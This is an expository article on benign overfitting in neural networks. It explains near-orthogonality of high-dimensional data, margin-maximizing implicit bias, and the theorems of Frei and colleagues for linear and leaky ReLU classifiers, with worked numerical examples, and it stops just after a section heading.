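# Benign overfitting in neural networks: near-orthogonality, orthogonal separability and high-dimensional data

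## What does it mean to fit wrong labels perfectly and still predict well?

Benign overfitting occurs when a machine learning model fits every example in its training data, including those with wrong labels, and still predicts new cases almost as well as any model could. Statistics textbooks long taught that a model flexible enough to reproduce the errors in its data should predict badly. Whether this holds for large neural networks became a pressing question because engineers often train them until they fit their data exactly. Mathematicians have since proved that benign overfitting occurs in linear models and some small neural networks, under strong assumptions about the data.

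Suppose a training set has n = 1,000 pictures, each labelled cat (+1) or dog (−1), and 100 of the labels are wrong. A neural network trains on this set until it outputs the given label for every picture. Its training error, the share of training examples on which its output differs from the given label, is then zero. This perfect fit is called interpolation, and it makes the network wrong about what 100 of the pictures actually show. On pictures it has never seen, the network might be wrong about one in ten, half, or almost none.

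The label noise rate, η, is the share of labels that have the wrong class, here 0.1. The clean test error is the error on new examples, judged against their true labels. The Bayes error is the lowest error any rule could reach, even with full knowledge of the data distribution. It is zero if the input always determines the class, and positive if the classes overlap. Randomly flipping labels at a rate below one half does not change which class is more likely for a given input, so the best rule for noisy labels is also the best rule for clean ones.

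Some papers, including *Benign Overfitting without Linearity* (Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett, 2023), measure test error against labels that carry the same noise as the training labels. The best possible test error is then close to η rather than zero. When the flips are independent of the input, the noisy test error equals η + (1 − 2η) times the clean test error. With η = 0.1, a clean error of zero corresponds to a noisy error of 10%, and a clean error of 10% to a noisy error of 18%.

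### Why random labels were a puzzle

The modern debate started with experiments on random labels. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, took CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and replaced every training label with a random one. A convolutional network with about 1.65 million weights reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels and 9.78% on the test pictures, about the same as guessing. When the same network was trained on the true labels, without any of the usual measures against overfitting, it also reached 100% on the training set, but it classified 85.75% of the test pictures correctly. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training pictures and 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.2% of the random labels, although the experimenters had not adjusted the training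 settings for the task.

They also corrupted only part of the CIFAR-10 labels. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level of corruption, while the test error rose steadily with the share of corrupted labels, towards the 90% expected from guessing among ten classes. So the networks learned from the signal left in the correct labels even as they memorised the wrong ones. The wrong labels also did some harm, and these experiments alone do not show that overfitting is benign.

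Classical statistical learning theory explains good prediction through capacity, a measure of how flexibly a class of models can fit arbitrary labels. One such measure is Rademacher complexity. Each of the n training inputs gets a random label of +1 or −1, and the complexity is how closely the best-fitting model in the class agrees with these labels, averaged over many draws. A class that can match any labels has a complexity of 1, the maximum. The usual bound on the test error is the training error plus a term of about this size, so for such a class the bound guarantees only that the test error is at most 100%.

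Zhang and colleagues showed that a network with one hidden layer and only 2n + d weights can reproduce any labels, including wrong ones, on n distinct inputs with d coordinates each. Their construction projects the inputs onto a line on which no two coincide, then sorts them by position. Each hidden neuron gets a threshold just below one input, so it responds to that input and all later ones but not to earlier ones. The first output weight can then be set to fit the first example, the second to fit the second without changing the output on the first, and so on.

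The same training procedure, with the same settings, also produced networks that fitted random labels. A class of networks with low capacity could not have fitted them, so we cannot defend the classical account by arguing that training reaches only a small, simple, low-capacity part of what the network could express.

None of this contradicts the classical theorems, which are conditional, as Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn point out in their philosophical paper *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (August 2026). A class of models has a guarantee that holds for every data distribution if and only if its capacity is low. A high-capacity class lacks that guarantee but may still predict well on particular distributions. They also argue that when labels are noisy, no bound on the gap between training and test error can approach zero. An interpolating model has zero training error, and its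 error on noisy test labels is at least the Bayes error for those labels, which is at least η. The gap is therefore at least η, however large n becomes. The survey *Deep learning* (2021) makes the same point more technically. Uniform convergence, the requirement that training and test error be close for all models in a class at once, cannot by itself explain why models that interpolate noise can predict well.

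Sterkenburg and colleagues prefer the name "benign interpolation". They follow the machine-learning researcher Alicia Curth, who objected that "overfitting" already implies bad prediction, so "benign overfitting" sounds like a contradiction. Others write "harmless interpolation". Mathematical papers on neural networks mostly still use the older name, "benign overfitting".

### Benign, tempered and catastrophic

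"Almost as well as possible" needs a limit to make it precise. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, sort training methods by what happens to their expected test error as n grows without end. For K equally common classes, with the error judged against true labels, the definitions are:

- **Benign:** the error tends to the Bayes error.
- **Tempered:** the error tends to a value above the Bayes error but below 1 − 1/K.
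- **Catastrophic:** the error tends to 1 − 1/K, the error of a uniformly random guess.

With two classes, guessing means an error of one half. With two classes that do not overlap, benign means an error of zero.

The simplest tempered method is one-nearest-neighbour classification, which gives each new input the label of the closest training example. It interpolates automatically, because the closest example to a training input is that input itself. If d stays fixed while n grows, the nearest neighbour of a new input gets ever closer and almost always has the same true label. But with probability η its recorded label is wrong, and the method copies the mistake. The clean test error therefore settles at about η. In the example of the cats and dogs, the method misclassifies about one new picture in ten, even with a very large training set. Each wrong label spoils the predictions in the region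 around it, and overfitting is benign only if new inputs hardly ever land in such regions.

The definitions don't specify what else may change as n grows. Mallinar and colleagues keep the data distribution and its dimension d fixed, and in that setting they classify deep networks trained on images as tempered. Many proofs of benign overfitting instead let d grow faster than n. A network could therefore be tempered when d is fixed and still be benign when d grows faster than n.

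### The first theorem: linear regression

The term "benign overfitting" comes from *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019), which studies predicting a number with a weighted sum of the input's coordinates. With more coordinates than examples, infinitely many choices of weights fit the noisy data exactly, and the theorem concerns the one with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). This solution overfits benignly if the inputs vary strongly in a few directions and weakly in very many others. The fit to the noise then spreads over the weak directions, and because a new input has only a small component along each, the noise hardly affects its prediction. Up to constant factors, the noise adds σ²(k/n + n/R) to the squared error, where σ² is the variance of the noise, n is the number of examples, k is the number of strong directions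 and R is the effective number of weak ones, which equals their actual number if they all have the same variance. With 1,000 examples, ten strong directions and a million equal weak ones, k/n + n/R is about 0.011. The total variance must also stay small relative to n, or the minimum-norm solution loses the signal. In finite dimensions, these conditions require many more dimensions than examples. With infinitely many dimensions and a fixed distribution, overfitting is benign only if the variances decay at a rate within a narrow range.

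### Networks, training and margins

For classification with neural networks there is no such formula for the solution, and the proofs have to start from the training process. The network in most of them has a single hidden layer of m neurons:

f(x) = a₁φ(⟨w₁, x⟩) + a₂φ(⟨w₂, x⟩) + … + aₘφ(⟨wₘ, x⟩)

Here ⟨w, x⟩ is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. Each neuron j has a vector of input weights wⱼ and an output weight aⱼ, and the sign of f(x) is the predicted class. The network is called two-layer because it has two layers of weights. The activation φ makes it nonlinear. The ReLU, φ(z) = max(0, z), keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. The leaky ReLU, φ(z) = max(γz, z) with γ between 0 and 1, shrinks negative values instead. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers and Leaky ReLU Networks from KKT Conditions* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023)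 analyses a version in which half of the output weights are fixed at +1/√m and the other half at −1/√m, and training changes only the input weights.

Training lowers a loss, usually the logistic loss, which is log(1 + exp(−y f(x))) for an example x with label y. The product y f(x), called the example's margin, is positive when the prediction agrees with the label, and the loss falls as the margin grows. Gradient descent lowers the average loss in small steps, each in the direction of steepest decrease. Gradient flow is the idealised version with infinitely small steps, which is often easier to analyse.

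The logistic loss never reaches zero, so training can continue long after the network has fitted every example. The effect of this further training is easiest to see in a linear classifier, which predicts the sign of ⟨w, x⟩. Suppose the data are linearly separable, meaning that some w gives every example a positive margin on its given label, even if that label is wrong. If the inputs are linearly independent, which requires d ≥ n, every possible labelling is separable because the equations ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ = yᵢ always have a solution.

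Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that on separable data the weights grow without limit, roughly in proportion to log t after t steps, while their direction converges to that of the maximum-margin solution, the w of smallest norm that gives every example a margin of at least 1. Because of the shape of the loss, an example's effect on the weights shrinks exponentially as its margin grows. Late in training, only the examples with the smallest margins still matter, and the weights end up pointing along a positive combination of those examples, each multiplied by its label. The preference for large margins comes from the training method, not from a term added to the loss, and such a tendency is called implicit bias. The monograph *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) compares its role to that of the minimum norm in regression,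 since each picks one solution out of infinitely many that fit the data.

The drift is very slow. For almost every dataset, the distance to the limiting direction shrinks like 1/log t, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps t, for example from a thousand to a million. A theorem about the maximum-margin solution therefore describes the limit of training, and an actual run may stop far from it.

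Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the result to networks in which multiplying all trained weights by a factor c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. ReLU and leaky ReLU networks have this property if they have no bias terms (constants added to a neuron's input) and no connections that skip layers. To compare margins fairly in such networks, one uses the normalised margin, which is the smallest margin in the training set divided by the norm of the weights raised to the same fixed power. Once the loss is low enough to guarantee that the network fits every example, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases under gradient flow. In their experiments with convolutional networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the normalised margin kept rising slowly after the networks had fitted the data.

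For networks, however, the limit need not be the maximum-margin solution. Lyu and Li proved only that any limiting direction is that of a Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) point of the maximum-margin problem. A KKT point is a setting of the weights that meets three conditions. First, every training example has a margin of at least 1. Second, the vector of all trained weights is a sum of the gradients of the examples' margins, each multiplied by a coefficient that is positive or zero. Third, only examples with a margin of exactly 1 have a positive coefficient. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, likens this to finding a point where a function has zero gradient. The gradient is zero at every minimum of a smooth function, but it can also be zero at points that are not minima.

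Every KKT point is the maximum-margin solution for linear classifiers, but not always for ReLU networks. In *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021) constructed a dataset on which randomly initialized gradient flow has a fixed positive probability of converging in direction to a KKT point that is not even a local optimum of the maximum-margin problem. The training method also matters. Soudry and colleagues note that adaptive methods such as Adam have a different bias, and *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) studies margins measured in norms other than the usual one.

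Frei and colleagues avoid the difficulty by proving their results for every KKT point, so it does not matter which one training approaches. But a large margin alone cannot explain good prediction, because the requirement of a margin of at least 1 applies equally to right and wrong labels. A separable training set with purely random labels also has a maximum-margin solution, and that solution predicts no better than chance. Whether a maximum-margin solution predicts well depends on how the inputs lie relative to one another.

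## When are the examples in a dataset nearly orthogonal?

Two vectors are orthogonal if they meet at a right angle, so that their inner product is zero. In d dimensions, at most d nonzero vectors can be mutually orthogonal, and random inputs are almost never exactly orthogonal. When d is large, however, independent random inputs are nearly orthogonal, and Frei and colleagues rely on this fact in their proofs for linear classifiers and leaky ReLU networks.

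### Random vectors in many dimensions

Suppose two inputs, x and x′, each have d coordinates, all drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The squared length of x is a sum of d squares that each average 1, so it is about d. The inner product of x and x′ is also a sum of d terms, but each term is as likely to be negative as positive, so they mostly cancel. The inner product has mean 0 and standard deviation √d. With d = 10,000, the squared lengths are about 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 141, while a typical inner product is only about 100 in magnitude.

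The cosine of the angle between two vectors is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. Here the cosine is about √d/d, or 1/√d, so the angle is near 90° when d is large. The last column of the table gives the sum of the absolute values of the cosines between one of 1,000 inputs and the other 999.

| d | Typical cosine | Typical angle | Sum of 999 absolute cosines |
|---|---|---|---|
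| 100 | 0.1 | 84° or 96° | about 80 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 89.4° or 90.6° | about 8 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 89.94° or 90.06° | about 0.8 |

Vaswani notes in *High Dim Prob & Lin Alg for ML* that the average squared length and the average squared inner product both equal d for any independent vectors, Gaussian or not, whose coordinates are uncorrelated with mean 0 and variance 1. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, derived the limiting distributions of all the pairwise angles among n random directions and of the most extreme angles. The extreme angles matter because a single pair of similar inputs can invalidate a proof that has to cover every pair.

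Small cosines between pairs are not enough to make a dataset nearly orthogonal, though. A theorem in lecture notes from the University of Washington shows that the number of vectors that fit in d dimensions, with every pair almost at a right angle, grows exponentially with d. Each inner product in such a large collection is tiny, but there are so many that their sum can far exceed the squared length of any one vector. The table shows the same effect on a smaller scale. Even with a million coordinates, an input's squared length is only about 1.25 times the sum of the absolute values of its inner products with 999 others.

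### The definition

Near-orthogonality is therefore a condition on the whole training set: every example's squared length must far exceed the sum of its inner products, in absolute value, with the other examples. Frei and colleagues use a stricter version that is easier to check, because it replaces the sum by n times the largest inner product:

smallest ‖xᵢ‖² ≥ c · q · n · largest |⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩|

Here ‖xᵢ‖ is the length of example i, and the largest inner product is taken over all pairs of different examples. The factor q corrects for unequal lengths. It is the largest squared length divided by the smallest, so it equals 1 if all examples are equally long. The constant c sets how strict the condition is. Their result requires c to be at least 3 for the linear maximum-margin classifier and at least 3/γ³ for a leaky ReLU network, which is 24 for γ = 0.5 and 3,000 for γ = 0.1.

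The correction for length can make the condition much harder to satisfy. Suppose all examples have the same length and we double one of them. Its inner products with the others double and q rises from 1 to 4, so the right-hand side can grow eightfold while the left-hand side stays the same. Near-duplicates are an even bigger obstacle to meeting the condition. If the same picture appears twice in the training set, the inner product of the two copies equals their squared length, and the condition fails however large d is.

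Labels do not appear in the condition at all, so flipping some of them has no effect on it. It does guarantee that a linear classifier can fit any labels, because nearly orthogonal examples are always linearly independent. To see why, suppose that some combination α₁x₁ + … + αₙxₙ were zero with not all the coefficients zero, and let αₖ be the largest of them in absolute value. Taking the inner product with xₖ gives

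αₖ‖xₖ‖² = −(sum over i ≠ k of αᵢ⟨xᵢ, xₖ⟩).

The right-hand side is at most |αₖ| times the sum of the absolute inner products, which is smaller than |αₖ|‖xₖ‖², so the two sides cannot be equal. Therefore, n cannot exceed d.

### Why proofs ask for d of order n² log n

In practice the condition demands far more than d ≥ n. For standard Gaussian inputs the calculation has four steps.

1. All n squared lengths are close to d, so q is close to 1 and the left-hand side is about d.
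2. There are about n²/2 pairs of examples, and each inner product behaves roughly like a Gaussian number with standard deviation √d. The largest of N such numbers is about √d · √(2 log N). With N = n²/2, this is at most about 2√(d log n).
3. The condition then becomes d ≥ c · n · 2√(d log n).
4. Dividing by √d and squaring both sides gives d ≥ 4c² n² log n.

With n = 1,000 and c = 3, the formula requires about 250 million coordinates. For a leaky ReLU network with γ = 0.5, it requires about 16 billion. Since c grows like 1/γ³, the required d grows like 1/γ⁶, so halving γ multiplies the required d by 64. These dimensions are sufficient for the proofs, but overfitting may still be benign at a smaller d.

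In *Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2022) make the first two steps rigorous for Gaussian inputs whose total variance is d and whose variance in any single direction stays below a constant. With probability at least 1 − 1/n¹⁰, all squared lengths are close to d and all inner products between different examples are at most of order √(d log n).

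The logarithm comes from using the largest inner product, and the n² comes from taking absolute values. If we instead add up one example's absolute inner products with the others, the total is about 0.8n√d, so d still has to exceed a multiple of n². If we kept the signs, the inner products would largely cancel and their sum would be of order √(nd), so d would only have to exceed a multiple of n. The definition doesn't rely on this cancellation, so it is safe for any labels and any weighting of the examples, but it requires more dimensions.

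So far the inputs have been pure noise. In the cluster model, an input is its true label times a mean vector μ, plus noise. The inner product of any two inputs therefore also contains ‖μ‖², with a plus sign if their true labels agree and a minus sign if they differ. Summed over n examples, this adds n‖μ‖², which must also be small compared with d. For data with several clusters, Frei and colleagues require d to be at least a large constant times the larger of n² log(n/δ) and n‖μ‖², where δ is the probability that the guarantee fails and μ is the longest of the cluster means. The signal must therefore make up much less than 1/n of an input's squared length, which is much less than 0.1% with 1,000 examples.

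### Counting directions instead of coordinates

The derivation assumed that every coordinate varies independently and by the same amount. Most data are not like this. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph, for example, tend to have similar values. The covariance matrix Σ records how much the inputs vary in each direction. Its eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_d are the variances along d perpendicular directions. For independent inputs with mean zero,

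- the average squared length is the trace, tr(Σ) = λ₁ + … + λ_d;
- the typical size of an inner product is the Frobenius norm, ‖Σ‖_F = √(λ₁² + … + λ_d²).

The typical cosine is therefore about ‖Σ‖_F/tr(Σ). If all the variances are equal, this is 1/√d, as before. In general it is 1/√D, where D = tr(Σ)²/‖Σ‖_F² is the effective dimension, so near-orthogonality depends on D rather than d. The effective number of weak directions in the previous section's linear regression theorem is the same quantity, computed without the strong directions. For inputs with independent sub-Gaussian components, whose extreme values are at least as rare as a Gaussian's, Frei and colleagues require tr(Σ)/‖Σ‖_F to be at least a constant times n log(6n²/δ). This means that D must again be at least about n², up to logarithmic factors.

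Suppose that inputs have a million coordinates, but ten directions carry 99% of the variance in equal shares, and the remaining 1% is spread evenly over the other directions. The effective dimension is then about 10.2. A typical cosine is 0.31, instead of the 0.001 that the number of coordinates would suggest, so a training set of even a few dozen examples is far from orthogonal. Even if the same ten directions together carry only 1% of the variance, the effective dimension is only about 91,000.

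A single high-variance direction can prevent the examples from being nearly orthogonal. Frei and colleagues give the example of a covariance matrix with one variance equal to d, one equal to the fourth root of d, and all others equal to 1. The strongest direction then has about as much variance as all the rest together, and D is about 4 however large d becomes. A nonzero mean shared by all inputs has a similar effect, because it adds the same positive amount to every inner product.

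This creates a tension if the strong direction also determines the label, because a stronger signal makes the condition harder to meet. Frei and colleagues consider a case where that direction has variance d^ρ and all others have variance 1. Their classifier predicts well only if ρ is above one half, so that the label's direction stands out from the noise. But for ρ between one half and 1, the trace is about d and the Frobenius norm is about d^ρ, so their ratio is only about d^(1−ρ). Keeping this ratio above n requires d to exceed n^(1/(1−ρ)), again up to logarithms. This bound is n^2.5 for ρ = 0.6 and n⁴ for ρ = 0.75. With 1,000 examples, n⁴ is a trillion coordinates.

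### Three meanings of "high-dimensional"

People use "high-dimensional" for data with many coordinates, models with many parameters, and data that vary by comparable amounts in many directions. The numbers of coordinates, parameters and directions can differ greatly, but they are equal in a linear model with equal variances, which has one weight and one direction per coordinate. Their equality in that case may be why discussions of benign overfitting often don't distinguish between them.

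Data with many coordinates need not span many directions. If we enlarge every picture in a dataset by turning each pixel into a block of ten by ten identical pixels, this multiplies d, every squared length and every inner product by 100, so the cosines between pictures don't change.

Adding parameters does not make the examples any closer to orthogonal, because the inputs and the angles between them stay the same. A two-layer network with a million hidden neurons and ten-dimensional inputs has ten million input weights, yet no set of eleven examples can be nearly orthogonal. The result of Frei and colleagues for leaky ReLU networks places no condition on the width m, which is also absent from their bound on the test error. The result therefore applies even to a network with two hidden neurons, but it requires nearly orthogonal data at any width.

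### Noise with heavier tails

The results so far assume Gaussian or sub-Gaussian noise, which rules out frequent extreme values. Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik (2025), in *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification*, show that for linear maximum-margin classifiers a much weaker assumption will do. They study the cluster model with noise of the form z = gWξ:

- The vector ξ has independent coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1. Their r-th absolute moment, the average of |ξⱼ|^r, must stay below a fixed bound for some r above 2 and at most 4.
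- The matrix W is fixed and gives the noise its covariance, Σ = WWᵀ.
- The positive random number g stretches or shrinks a whole example. The average of g² is 1, and both g^ℓ for some ℓ ≥ 2 and 1/g^k for some k above 2 and at most 4 must have finite averages, which limits how often examples are extremely long or extremely short.

Unlike a Gaussian, heavy-tailed distributions do not have finite moments of every order, and the fewer they have, the more often extreme values occur. Because of g, the examples can also differ widely in length. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore rescale every noise vector to length 1 and require only that the matrix of cosines be close to the identity matrix, so they need no factor like q. The ratio tr(Σ)/‖Σ‖_F again takes the place of √d, and near-orthogonality again requires many directions with roughly equal variances.

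The theorem requires more dimensions when the tails are heavier. The table gives this requirement, ignoring constants, for equal variances and bounded g (ℓ = ∞). The signal μ must also be strong enough.

| Noise | Sufficient dimension |
|---|---|
| Sub-Gaussian | n² |
| r = 4 | n³ |
| r = 3 | n^3.67 |
| r = 2.5 | n^6.5 |
| r = 2.1 | n^30.5 |

Fewer dimensions suffice when only length varies. If ξ is Gaussian and only g has heavy tails, n^(2+2/ℓ) dimensions are enough, which is n³ in the worst case the theorem allows, ℓ = 2. Hashimoto and colleagues credit Wang and Thrampoulidis (2022) with proving that only about n log n dimensions suffice for purely Gaussian noise with equal variances and a fairly weak signal, using special properties of that distribution.

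The steep exponents in the table probably come from the proof more than from benign overfitting itself. In simulations with d = n^1.8, Hashimoto and colleagues drew the noise from heavy-tailed Student's t-distributions. With r = 2.1, 2.4 and 3.0, the test error fell towards the lowest possible value as n grew, although for r = 2.1 the theorem would require n^30.5 dimensions. With r = 1.8 and 1.9, where the variance is infinite, the classifiers predicted poorly with and without label noise. This suggests a real boundary near two finite moments, but nobody has proved that benign overfitting fails below it, and the case of exactly two is also open. The theorem covers only linear classifiers, so for neural networks the proofs of Frei and colleagues still depend on sub-Gaussian noise to make the inputs nearly orthogonal.

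## Why can near-orthogonality make memorised errors harmless?

If the training examples are nearly orthogonal, a classifier can memorise each one's label, right or wrong, along a direction that other inputs barely share. The memorised label then determines the output on that example but has little effect on other inputs. The class signal is common to all examples, so it adds up across them.

### A worked example

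Take the cluster model with n = 100 examples, d = 10⁷ coordinates, standard Gaussian noise and a mean vector μ of squared length 3,000. Ten of the 100 recorded labels are wrong. Frei and colleagues explain their theorems with a general version of this case and a very simple classifier, which predicts the sign of ⟨w, x⟩ for

w = y₁x₁ + y₂x₂ + … + y₁₀₀x₁₀₀.

Here yᵢ is the recorded label of example i. Each correctly labelled example adds μ to this sum and each wrongly labelled one subtracts it, so w = 80μ + ζ, where ζ is the sum of the 100 noise vectors, each multiplied by its yᵢ. The length of 80μ is about 4,400, and that of ζ is about √(100 × 10⁷), or 31,600. The signal, 80μ, therefore makes up less than 2% of the squared length of w.

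To see whether this classifier fits a wrong label, take one of the ten mislabelled examples, xₖ. Its margin yₖ⟨w, xₖ⟩ has three parts:

- The example's own term is its squared length, about 10,003,000.
- Of the other 99 examples, 90 have correct labels and nine have wrong ones, so their sum contains 81μ. This pulls the output towards the true label and contributes −81 × 3,000 = −243,000.
- The noise adds a random amount with a standard deviation of about 32,000.

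The total is about 9,760,000, so the classifier outputs the wrong label it was given. For a correctly labelled example, the others add 79 × 3,000 = 237,000, and the margin is about 10,240,000. The classifier therefore interpolates, meaning it fits every training label, including the wrong ones.

For a new input x = μ + z with true label +1, the signal part of ⟨w, x⟩ is 80 × 3,000 = 240,000. The random part comes almost entirely from the inner product of ζ and z, and its standard deviation is about 31,900. The signal is therefore about 7.5 standard deviations above zero. A Gaussian variable falls that far below its mean with probability about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, so the clean test error is practically zero.

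The difference arises because a training input has an inner product of ten million with its own copy in w, while a new input has no copy there. Each training example adds only 3,000 of signal to the new input's output, along with noise of about the same size. Over n examples, the signal grows in proportion to n, but the noise grows only in proportion to √n. The wrong labels reduce the signal, which would be 300,000, or 9.3 standard deviations, if all 100 labels were correct. But the output is still so many standard deviations from zero that this reduction has no practical effect on the error.

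These data are nearly orthogonal. The inner product of two examples is 3,000 or −3,000 plus noise with a standard deviation of about 3,160, so its absolute value averages about 3,600. The squared length of an example is therefore about 28 times the sum of its 99 absolute inner products. The stricter condition of Frei and colleagues uses the largest of the 4,950 inner products, typically about 14,600. This gives a ratio of just under 7, or about 6 with the cautious bound used to derive d ≥ 4c²n² log n. Either value is enough for linear classifiers, but for leaky ReLU networks a ratio of just under 7 is enough only if γ is about 0.77 or more.

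### The signal can be too weak or too strong

The same calculation for other lengths of μ shows how much room there is. The ratio in the second column is the stricter one.

| Squared length of μ | Near-orthogonality ratio | Margin on a flipped example | Signal on a new input, in standard deviations | Clean test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | about 8 | 9,980,000 | 0.76 | 22% |
| 1,000 | about 8 | 9,920,000 | 2.5 | 0.6% |
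| 3,000 | about 7 | 9,760,000 | 7.5 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 20,000 | about 3 | 8,400,000 | 48 | negligible |
| 200,000 | about 0.5 | −6,000,000 | 335 | negligible |

When the squared length is 300, the classifier memorises the training set but predicts badly. When it is 200,000, the classifier predicts the true class of the mislabelled examples, so it no longer interpolates. The maximum-margin classifier would still interpolate because the examples are linearly independent, but it would have to give the mislabelled examples much more weight than the others.

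In general, the sum fits wrong labels if ‖μ‖² is well below d/n, and it predicts well if ‖μ‖² is well above √(d/n). Both conditions can hold whenever d is much larger than n. The proofs require d above n² only because they do not rely on the noise cancelling.

### What training finds instead of the plain sum

Frei and colleagues prove that on nearly orthogonal data the classifiers that training approaches closely resemble this sum. Their decision boundaries are those of a weighted sum s₁y₁x₁ + … + sₙyₙxₙ in which every coefficient sᵢ is positive and the largest is at most τ times the smallest. When τ is a modest constant, they call this a nearly uniform average. With c for the strictness of near-orthogonality and q for the ratio of the largest to the smallest squared length, as before, the two results are:

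- **Linear classifiers.** If c ≥ 3, the maximum-margin solution has this form with τ = q(1 + 2/(cq − 2)).
- **Leaky ReLU networks.** If c ≥ 3/γ³, every KKT point gives every input the same class as a linear classifier of this form, with τ = (q/γ²)(1 + 2/(γcq − 2)).

For examples of equal length, the linear bound is 3 when c = 3 and about 1.02 when c = 100. In the worked example, the bound allows the coefficients to differ by about 40%, but they differ by about 5%. The mislabelled examples have the larger coefficients because they need extra weight to overcome the effect of the others.

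The proof for linear classifiers uses only the KKT conditions. Under these conditions, w = λ₁y₁x₁ + … + λₙyₙxₙ, where every λᵢ is nonnegative and can be positive only if example i has a margin of exactly 1.

1. Consider the example with the largest coefficient, λₘₐₓ. Its own term contributes λₘₐₓ times its squared length to its margin. Near-orthogonality limits what all the others can subtract to a fraction 1/(cq) of λₘₐₓ times the smallest squared length.
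2. If λₘₐₓ were larger than 1/(1 − 1/(cq)) divided by the smallest squared length, this margin would exceed 1. The coefficient would then have to be zero, which is a contradiction. This gives an upper bound on all coefficients.
3. Every example needs a margin of at least 1. By the upper bound, the other examples can supply at most 1/(cq − 1) of it, so the example's own term has to supply the rest. This gives a lower bound on every coefficient.
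4. Dividing the upper bound by the lower one gives τ.

Since every coefficient is positive, every example has a margin of exactly 1, including the mislabelled ones. No example is redundant, and none dominates.

For the network too, the KKT conditions make each neuron's weight vector a combination of the training inputs. Each input's coefficient now includes the activation's slope there, which is 1 or γ. Because this slope is never zero, an example's own term again determines the sign of each neuron's response to it. Neurons with a positive output weight respond positively to examples labelled +1 and negatively to those labelled −1, so they all have the same weight vector, v. Neurons with a negative output weight do the reverse and share a vector u. The network's output is then a positive multiple of φ(⟨v, x⟩) − φ(⟨u, x⟩). Because the leaky ReLU φ is strictly increasing, the output is positive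 exactly when ⟨v − u, x⟩ is positive, and v − u is a positive multiple of λ₁y₁x₁ + … + λₙyₙxₙ.

A network of any width therefore has a flat decision boundary on such data, although it can represent curved ones. This means the theorem explains how a network can memorise noise harmlessly only when a linear classifier can do so too. The argument also requires the leaky ReLU's nonzero slope for negative inputs. An ordinary ReLU has slope zero there, so an example's own term can vanish from a neuron, and the argument no longer holds. Gradient flow on the leaky network converges in direction to such a KKT point from any starting weights, but the theorem doesn't bound how long it takes to get close.

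The ratio τ limits the share of wrong labels that the proofs allow. In the worst case, every mislabelled example has a coefficient τ times that of the correct ones, and the correct labels outweigh the wrong ones only if the noise rate η is below 1/(1 + τ). Frei and colleagues allow noise rates of up to 49% for linear classifiers, but only up to 0.49γ² for leaky ReLU networks, which is about 12% for γ = 0.5 and 0.5% for γ = 0.1. This sharp drop probably comes from the proof, because the coefficients are all equal when the examples are exactly orthogonal and equally long. The KKT conditions then reduce to the same equation for each coefficient, λᵢ‖xᵢ‖²(1 + γ²)/2 = 1, but the general bound still allows a ratio of 1/γ².

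### Two kinds of data

A nearly uniform average predicts well only if the data contain a signal that survives averaging. Frei and colleagues prove this for two distributions.

In the first, the inputs have independent sub-Gaussian coordinates with mean zero, and the true label is the sign of the first coordinate. The variance of this coordinate, λ₁, must be large compared with the square root of the sum of the other squared variances. The excess test error is at most of the order of that square root divided by λ₁, up to a logarithmic factor. This error comes from inputs whose first coordinate is close to zero, so the theorem also assumes that such inputs are not too common. In the earlier example with variance d^ρ in the label's direction, the bound becomes d^(1/2 − ρ). For ρ = 0.75 and a trillion coordinates, roughly what 1,000 examples require, the bound is about 0.1%, ignoring constants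 and logarithms.

The second distribution has k equally likely clusters, each with its own mean and true label. The means must be nearly orthogonal to one another, with squared lengths at least a large multiple of k times their largest inner product, and the number of examples must exceed a multiple of k² log k. Here the excess error is at most

exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(C k² d)),

where μ is the shortest mean and C is a constant. The same quantity appears in the worked example. There, n‖μ‖⁴/d is 90, and multiplying it by (1 − 2η)² = 0.64 gives 57.6, which is close to the square of 7.5. The theorem doesn't formally cover the two opposite clusters of that example, but Frei and colleagues note that a small modification of the proof does. Because k can grow with d, the label can depend on many directions at once, unlike in the first distribution.

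### Adding a constant term

So far the linear classifier has had no constant term, so its boundary passes through the origin. Most classifiers used in practice have a constant term, which is equivalent to giving every input an extra coordinate equal to 1. This raises every inner product by 1, which has a negligible effect in the worked example because the inner products there are in the thousands.

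A bias term can matter when some inputs are very short. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term*, Kondo (2025) added one to the heavy-tailed model of Hashimoto and colleagues and proved that benign overfitting still occurs. The proof needs an additional condition on the total variance tr(Σ). Without label noise and with a signal of moderate strength, tr(Σ) must be at least of order n² if very short and very long examples are rare, and up to about n³ if they are as common as the model allows. With label noise, the required variance is larger by a factor of 1/η.

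If the noise varies equally in all directions, the older conditions are stricter than the new one, so the constant term has no effect on the required dimension. With unequal variances, the new condition can be the strictest. Kondo cautions that the new condition is sufficient but not necessary, and that the extra factors may come from the method of proof. The factor 1/η supports this suspicion because it grows as wrong labels become rarer but disappears when there are none.

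### Dependence on the norm

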